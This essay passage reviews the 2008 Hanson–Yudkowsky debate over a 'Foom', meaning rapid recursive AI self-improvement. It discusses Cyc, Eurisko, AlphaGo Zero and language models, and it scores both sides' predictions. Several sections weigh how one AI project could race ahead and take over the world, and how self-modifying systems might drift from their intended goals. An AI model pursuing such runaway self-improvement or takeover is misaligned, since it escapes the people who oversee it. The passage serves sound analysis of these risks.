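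Before writing his reply, Hanson asked an AI mailing list on November 29 for the best critiques of Cyc as it then stood. Reed (2008), a former Cycorp employee, answered in *Seeking CYC critiques*. Reed knew of no recent critiques but described two disappointments. In Project Halo, a competition in answering chemistry questions, Cyc reasoned from principles and justified its answers in detail, but the judges marked it down because the justifications were too complex and it took too long. The other two teams used modules built for particular kinds of problem, while Cycorp mostly relied on its general-purpose reasoner. Cycorp also built tools meant to let experts in a field extend the knowledge base quickly by themselves. According to Reed, these never met the company's expectations, and its ontologists still had to step in.

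Hanson published "I Heart Cyc" on December 1 and mentioned neither disappointment in it. He wrote that Lenat had learned from Eurisko that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, which was the reason for entering knowledge by hand. He added that anyone who thought Lenat had built the best AI ever should take this lesson seriously. Many people had criticized Cyc's design choices, but Hanson thought that any project of that size would attract such disputes and that no other source of knowledge came close to Cyc in size, scope and integration.

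Hanson concluded from this that Foom was less plausible, because if architecture matters less than people think, a better architecture is less likely to let one project race ahead of everyone else. The inference is sound, but it depends on Lenat having interpreted his own experience correctly. Eurisko's history also contains evidence for the opposite view, since its self-editing became productive only after people had redesigned how it represented heuristics.

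Hanson wrote that Cyc had only a small fraction of human common sense and gave little cause for optimism about human-level AI in the near future. He also did not see how it could be very dangerous while it could only draw conclusions and ask questions.

### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that Cyc had almost no knowledge. His test for any supposed AI was to replace every English name in it with a random token and see what it could still do. Deep Blue, the IBM chess program, would play exactly as well as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple sets of axioms for consistency, but he considered the rest fake. Cyc also had no probabilistic reasoning and no way to sense or act.

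Hanson objected that people would fail the test too. If someone replaced every word you spoke or heard with a new random token, you could no longer hold a conversation, although you would know as much as before. This is a fair point about conversation, but it does not quite answer Yudkowsky, whose point was about the names inside the system. If those names were replaced consistently, Cyc would still draw the same conclusions, such as that the parent who sees a first step is smiling. No user could read the tokens in its answer, however. So the test does not show that Cyc reasons any worse than Deep Blue, but it does raise the question of what connects Cyc's tokens to parents and smiles, apart from the people who read them.

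One commenter suggested that Cyc's statements might themselves determine what its tokens refer to. With its names replaced by arbitrary tokens, "The cat is on the mat" could just as well mean that the dog is under the sofa. Adding a description of the animal's pupils would rule out dogs, and a large enough set of statements might fit only one interpretation. Cryptographers use the same idea when they ask how long a coded message must be before it has only one possible solution. Even if this works, it shows only that an outside observer with enough computing power could tell what Cyc's tokens refer to, not that Cyc could recognize a cat.

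Yudkowsky also compared Cyc with a chimpanzee, whose brain he considered far more sophisticated. He said you can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs that read "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but you cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Hanson replied that computers already do many things that chimpanzees cannot. He thought researchers should develop whatever weak abilities were most likely to lead to stronger ones, but said "surely we just don't know" whether answering encyclopedia questions is the best place to start.

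A commenter named Marcello made what was probably the best argument against Cyc. He argued that information counts as knowledge only if something can use it to get more of what it wants. A dollar bill is not money on an island where nobody has seen one, and he thought the statements in Cyc had lost their value in much the same way. As evidence, he pointed to the board game Go. Hundreds of books could help a motivated reader become a strong amateur, but by his account no program in 2008 played at that level. The hard part was building an architecture that could use this easily available information.

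Hanson had said that since nobody knew how to build the equivalent of a baby, researchers should collect what knowledge they could, even without knowing exactly which parts they would need. He now added that anyone who hoped for AIs that could read human writing had even more reason to hope for AIs that could use Cyc, which was more structured and easier to parse. He expected that AIs could feasibly use Cyc well before they could read ordinary text. One commenter was unwilling to assume this. Another asked whether skeptics really expected an AI to skip curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia and the open web.

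The Go example is stronger against books than against Cyc, which came with a program that could draw conclusions from its contents. But Hanson's case depended on other projects using Cyc's knowledge in new architectures, and Marcello's objection applies fully to that. Hanson had written that if knowledge was anywhere near as important as Lenat thought, serious AI projects should import Cyc's. Don Geddis, another commenter, pointed out that none had. He argued that either AI researchers disliked Cyc enough to hold back their own work, or it contained little of value. Someone replied that there were hardly any well-funded attempts at general AI, and that none had got far enough to need Cyc. That is possible, and outsiders had access to only part of the knowledge base. Even so, the result so far was against Hanson by the test he had proposed.

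### Cyc and Eurisko in the rest of the debate

Both systems came up again over the following ten days. On December 2 Yudkowsky wrote that Cyc would not worry him even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. In a comment on the December 5 post "Sustained Strong Recursion", he likened Engelbart to Eurisko because each had made an improvement that helped too little to make many more possible. On December 7 he listed entering common-sense facts as one of five popular ways people hope to get AI without understanding intelligence. On December 8 he took Hanson's fondness for Cyc as a sign that the two had extremely different pictures of how intelligence works.

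On December 6, Hanson wrote that by "content" he meant anything within an architecture that helps a mind direct its attention well, not mainly facts like the capital of France. He said babies inherit much of it in their genes and get more from their parents. In "Wrapping Up", on December 7, he defined content as a system's small, modular features and architecture as its most important and least modular ones. He also asked how many architectural insights a Foom would need. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold, which he thought was far too little to take over the world. In his experience, AI researchers kept rearranging a few old architectural ideas in systems "starved for content".

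On December 11, Yudkowsky stated the opposite view, that intelligence is about being able to learn many things rather than knowing them, and that it is mostly a matter of architecture.

### Needing knowledge and entering it by hand

By this time the debaters were often arguing about two of Lenat's claims as if they were one. Lenat believed that a lack of knowledge held AI back, and that people should supply the first large store of it by hand. One can accept the first claim and reject the second. Yudkowsky's comparison with a tape recorder, his token test and "Artificial Addition" all count against typing in facts, but they do not show that an AI with a good architecture could manage without getting a great deal of knowledge from somewhere.

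In his December 11 post, Yudkowsky wrote that a well-designed mind would need some data, but far less than a person does. He wrote that a small group of programmers acting as teachers, followed by a huge supply of electronic data, would be enough. Hanson thought an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity had accumulated. They disagreed about how much knowledge an AI would need, and about whether one project could get it quickly without help from other projects.

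If hand entry were the only way to give an AI knowledge, it would have been the better argument against a Foom, because no AI could improve within weeks or hours while it waited for people to type in what it needed. If an AI could instead learn from existing text and data, its need for knowledge might delay a Foom without preventing it. Hanson would then have to show that AIs would get their knowledge largely from one another, and so advance together.

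On December 3 Yudkowsky pointed out that AI programmers did not buy ready-made knowledge for their systems. Different architectures stored what they had learned in incompatible forms, so it was easier for each program to relearn everything from raw examples. He expected this to keep improvements inside the project that made them. Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in many designs and then settle on common standards, and that groups who share improvements tend to beat loners who start from scratch. He thought academics neglected sharing because they cared more about papers than working systems, and that Cyc was an attempt to correct this. Cyc "may or may not jump-start a sharing AI community," he wrote, but he was certain that AI would not happen without a lot of content.

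## How later evidence and commentators judged the two readings

### Attempts to check Eurisko

Hanson and Yudkowsky both relied on Lenat's own account of Eurisko, which outsiders could not check because he never released the source code. In 2009 a member of LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, proposed rebuilding the program in a post titled *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* The member knew of no serious attempt to confirm Lenat's results in almost thirty years, and suggested that Eurisko might be a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.

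Another reader put Lenat's detailed papers online, but one participant still could not work out the main loop after half an hour with them. Lenat's 1983 paper describes the loops in prose, without most of the details a programmer would need. Anyone who rebuilt Eurisko from it would have had to invent those details, so a new version could have tested Lenat's general approach but not his particular results.

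One commenter thought Eurisko's improvements to itself were trivial and that Lenat could easily have made them by hand. The commenter saw the Traveller victories as a success for machine learning in a game whose rules were all in the program. Someone objected that Eurisko had applied its lessons to the new rules of 1982. The commenter answered that this was only a slightly different version of the same game, and asked for a substantial body of automatically written code that was useful for something other than games. Eurisko does not meet that standard, but the standard is stricter than it needs to be, because even a small change counts as recursive if it makes later changes easier. Eurisko's new kinds of slot may have done this, but Lenat did not measure how much they helped.

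Yudkowsky opposed the project for another reason. He wanted AI that could change itself without losing its intended goals, and he thought this required a precise theory of how such a system works. Eurisko kept whatever seemed to work, so he was glad that its code was unpublished. He called this approach "a path that leads to shattered planets, if it were followed far enough," though he added that Eurisko was only a first step along it. One participant replied that a rebuilt Eurisko would provide some evidence about intelligence from something other than animal brains. Another pointed out that trial and error had produced airplanes before theory did. Yudkowsky's worry makes sense if tinkering could push k past 1 without warning, but Eurisko helps little in judging how likely that is, because no one knew how far below 1 its k had been.

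In 2013 another LessWrong post, *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, proposed an easier test. If standard machine learning could design an equally good fleet, Lenat's victories would be evidence more about Traveller than about Eurisko; if it could not, Eurisko might be special. The post suggests that Traveller was easy to beat by simulating many battles, but does not report an attempt. Commenters suggested that Lenat had gained a great deal just by automating the dice and bookkeeping, and that many of his opponents were there to role-play while he was there to win. One commenter posted a list of the 1981 fleet, with 75 ships of a "Eurisko" class and 21 of other kinds, which matches the total of 96 that Lenat reported.

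The best evidence for the post's suspicion comes from Lenat, who wrote that a similar but less extreme fleet took second place in 1981. Its designer apparently had no program like Eurisko, so a person could find the main idea, which was to use many fairly small, well-armored ships. Eurisko may have contributed mostly by taking that idea to an extreme and adding the specialist ships. Online critics also say that the game's rulebook had already set out different tournament rules for each year, so some of the 1982 changes may have been unrelated to Lenat. Parts of their case rest on memories of old forum discussions.

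### The source code

Lenat said in later years that he had not kept a copy of AM or Eurisko. In his thesis, he had joked about which four files to take to "steal AM". White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* searching for those file names in November 2023, about three months after Lenat's death, and finding the files in SAILDART, a public archive of old Stanford files, along with Eurisko and some files on Traveller. A password had protected Lenat's files while he was alive.

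Another programmer then ran Eurisko "with almost no changes" on Medley, a revived version of the Lisp system from Xerox. The Medley Interlisp Project's *2024 Medley Interlisp Annual Report* confirmed that Eurisko was running. The program now comes with short instructions, so anyone can load and run it.

The surviving code confirms that Eurisko existed as a working program, and programmers can now read its main loop. It is still unclear whether Eurisko achieved what Lenat said it did, since nobody appears to have published a run that reproduces the winning fleet or the program's discoveries about its own code. The surviving version also seems to date from 1981, so it may lack some of what Lenat described in 1983.

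A convincing test would leave Eurisko to run unattended, because Lenat had regularly pruned its heuristics and credited himself with 60% of the win. It would also compare Eurisko with a simple search that used the same battle simulator. With the code available, researchers could try to measure k for Eurisko, which Lenat never did.

### What the debaters said later

In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital about whether the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Yudkowsky led the audience vote 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 afterwards. Hanson doubted that the shift meant much, since contrarians usually gain votes in such debates.

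In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his written summary on Overcoming Bias, Hanson still counted Lenat's diagnosis of Eurisko as a reason to think that powerful architectural insights are rare. But he acknowledged that Cyc did not learn fast despite all its content. He wrote that it might not have enough content yet, or that "perhaps Lenat sought the wrong content or format." Yudkowsky said in the same year that the case for Cyc was being increasingly falsified.

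If Cyc had too little content or the wrong content, Hanson's general view remains tenable. A wrong format would be a bigger problem for him, because the format of a knowledge base determines what a program can do with that content and is therefore at least partly a matter of architecture. Lenat and Brown had already stressed the importance of representation in 1984.

The next major exchange was about Go, the game that a commenter had used against Cyc in 2008. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that DeepMind's new Go program favored his side. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and became superhuman in three days. It was also simpler than its predecessor, with one neural network instead of two. Yudkowsky had understood Hanson to say that accumulated human knowledge would prevent rapid gains, but the program played better without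 centuries of that knowledge. In about two years, Go programs had gone from being nowhere near beating a professional to far surpassing humans. This happened without the kind of self-improvement he had emphasized in 2008, so he concluded that reality had been more extreme than his own position.

Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience, but replied that people also had everything they needed to learn Go and still took centuries. The comparison is good evidence that a learning program can outpace human culture when it can test its ideas quickly. Lenat had reached a similar conclusion about Eurisko, which did best in fields where a computer could run simulations. But the Go comparison doesn't show how fast an AI could learn medicine or engineering, where many tests require waiting for something to happen in the world.

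Hanson answered that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He had never denied that architecture matters a great deal in a simple tool. His claim was that the mass of detail matters more than the overall design in systems that do many different things, which in his experience need complicated combinations of tools. He acknowledged that both views were hard to prove wrong.

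One commenter on Hanson's reply, who leaned toward his view, said they would change their mind if AI systems became steadily more capable over the years without becoming more complex. Language models have since come fairly close to this. Daniel Kokotajlo later commented on Yudkowsky's post that much of its argument also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. A very simple, standard design with a great deal of computing power had beaten many specialized programs at their own tasks, without further training for those tasks.

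In an exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that Hanson had not expected something like GPT-3 to exist, because Hanson thought AIs would need separate training in many fields. Yudkowsky recalled arguing in the debate that people can design cars without having a special brain region for it.

### Scoring the 2008 predictions

In 2023 a LessWrong user reviewed the debate book to see whose predictions had done better, and published the results as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. The reviewer searched the book for Yudkowsky's example about designing cars and could not find it. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI with human-level ability in one difficult field would be able to learn many others, but that claim about breadth does not imply that the AI's design would be simple.

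For each prediction, the reviewer asked which debater's followers would have been more surprised by what happened. The table words every prediction so that Yudkowsky agrees with it and Hanson disagrees.

| Prediction | Who came closer | The reviewer's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach. | Yudkowsky | Leading AI systems have no need of Cyc and can do far more. |
| AI will arrive before computer emulations of human brains. | Yudkowsky, by a little | AI was well on its way, while emulations were as distant as in 2008. |
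| AIs will find it hard to exchange what they have learned. | Hanson | Developers routinely adapt a trained network to new uses. |
| Improvements to one AI project will mostly stay there. | Hanson | A better transformer, the standard network design, would help with text, speech and images alike. |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power. | Hanson | Nearly all the progress since 2012 depended on more computing power. |
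| Human content matters little, given the right architecture. | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but GPT-4 needed a large share of all human writing. |
| A handful of big insights will be enough. | Hanson, tentatively | Recent progress looked like many small refinements. |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, though someone who gave Cyc enough weight might call it a tie. A 2022 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum had produced a similar view, that Cyc had failed but Hanson's emphasis on computing power and content had held up.

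Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power. In 2008 he estimated that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. The computing power used for machine learning then doubled roughly every six months between 2012 and 2020. One commenter defended him by arguing that researchers in 2008 would have got a long way on their own hardware if they had been given today's papers, but would have had to invent the methods first if they had been given only today's chips. This is plausible, but it concerns what was possible in principle, and anyone who expected algorithms alone to drive progress would still have been badly surprised.

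Commenters objected more to the verdict on exchanging content. Several would have given that point to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train new models from scratch. Others replied that researchers can combine two networks by averaging their internal settings. But this generally works only if the networks began from the same starting point, which rules out most pairs of language models built by different companies. A model can also learn from another model's output, but this doesn't require sharing any internal structure. Hanson was right that designs would converge on a standard. It is less clear that this led to the trade he expected in ready-made knowledge, of which Cyc had been his main example.

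Another commenter thought the review was too kind to Hanson in general. The commenter argued that Hanson admired Cyc because he believed intelligence requires a great many separately engineered skills, which should have made deep learning look hopeless to him. The objection is serious because "content" can mean two things. The billions of learned settings in a language model might count as content under Hanson's broad definition, in which case the success of these models supports him. But if content has to come from thousands of separate contributions by tool builders, a single training method that produces all of it at once counts against him. The debate book contains support for both readings.

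One commenter rejected the idea of placing views on a scale from Hanson to Yudkowsky, arguing that deep learning had contradicted both men in different ways. This seems right about how AI would be built, since in 2008 neither expected the most general AI systems to come from training one large network to predict text.

### What language models imply about Lenat's two claims

Lenat claimed that AI lacks knowledge and that people must enter that knowledge by hand. Language models make it easier to separate these claims than any argument did in 2008, and they are strong evidence against the second. Models now correctly interpret sentences like Lenat's about the police and the demonstrators without anyone first giving them a formal description of police. They learned the relevant knowledge and grammar together from enormous numbers of examples. Their developers largely skipped curated databases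 and trained them directly on Wikipedia and the open web, a prospect that one commenter had questioned in 2008. Hanson was also wrong to expect that AIs would be able to use Cyc well before they could read ordinary text.

The claim that AI needs a lot of knowledge has done much better. The reviewer noted that the report on PaLM 2, a Google language model, listed 18 people as having worked on its data, more than it listed for its architecture. Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed mind to need far less data than a person does, but language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. He could reply that they are not well designed in his sense. Still, the most general AI systems so far have needed huge quantities of human content, and one of the commenters would have given Hanson the point for that reason.

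AlphaGo Zero doesn't negate this. It could learn without human games because it had the rules and could play an unlimited number of games against itself. Few other subjects offer anything similar. Even DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information, began by learning from human players.

Entering knowledge by hand would have held back a Foom for years, but any project with enough computing power can train on existing text in months. Hanson was right that content is important, but this is therefore a weaker argument against a Foom than it seemed in 2008. Competitors with access to much the same text, or the cost of computing power, are more likely to slow a single project down.

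### Signs of self-improvement in 2026

AI now does some of the work of building its successors, so k has become a practical question. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt, October 2026). The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

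In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The two statements can both be true, since AI might do a large share of the work while the remaining problems get harder, leaving the overall pace nearly unchanged. But the October report deserves more weight because it includes measurements.

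The strongest sign of acceleration is OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training data, would suggest a slowdown.

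A sevenfold speed-up can occur with k below 1. In Yudkowsky's compiler example, feedback multiplied the original gain by 1/(1 − k). The same formula applies if people supply improvements at a constant rate and each one leads to others, so a k of about 0.86 would make progress seven times as fast as it would be without feedback. Even if AI's own contributions explained the entire speed-up, progress could settle at the new rate. With k above 1 it would keep accelerating, and comparing two periods cannot show which is happening.

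The speed-up may also have other causes, such as more computing power or better ideas from human researchers. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky illustrated why this matters with two chess programs. Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 on a computer that performed 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached about 3,200 on one that performed 2.4 billion. No one could have learned from the ratings alone that better algorithms had made the difference. He argued that forecasters should model how progress depends on each input, including researchers' effort and computing power, instead of extending a single curve.

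To estimate k from the 2026 figures, a laboratory would have to separate the improvements AI produced from the rest, then measure how much they increased AI's later contributions. DeepMind's 88% helps, but it counts code changes rather than measuring their value. It also suggests that the process is not yet a closed loop. People still choose much of what to try and keep, as Lenat did when he went through Eurisko's results each morning.
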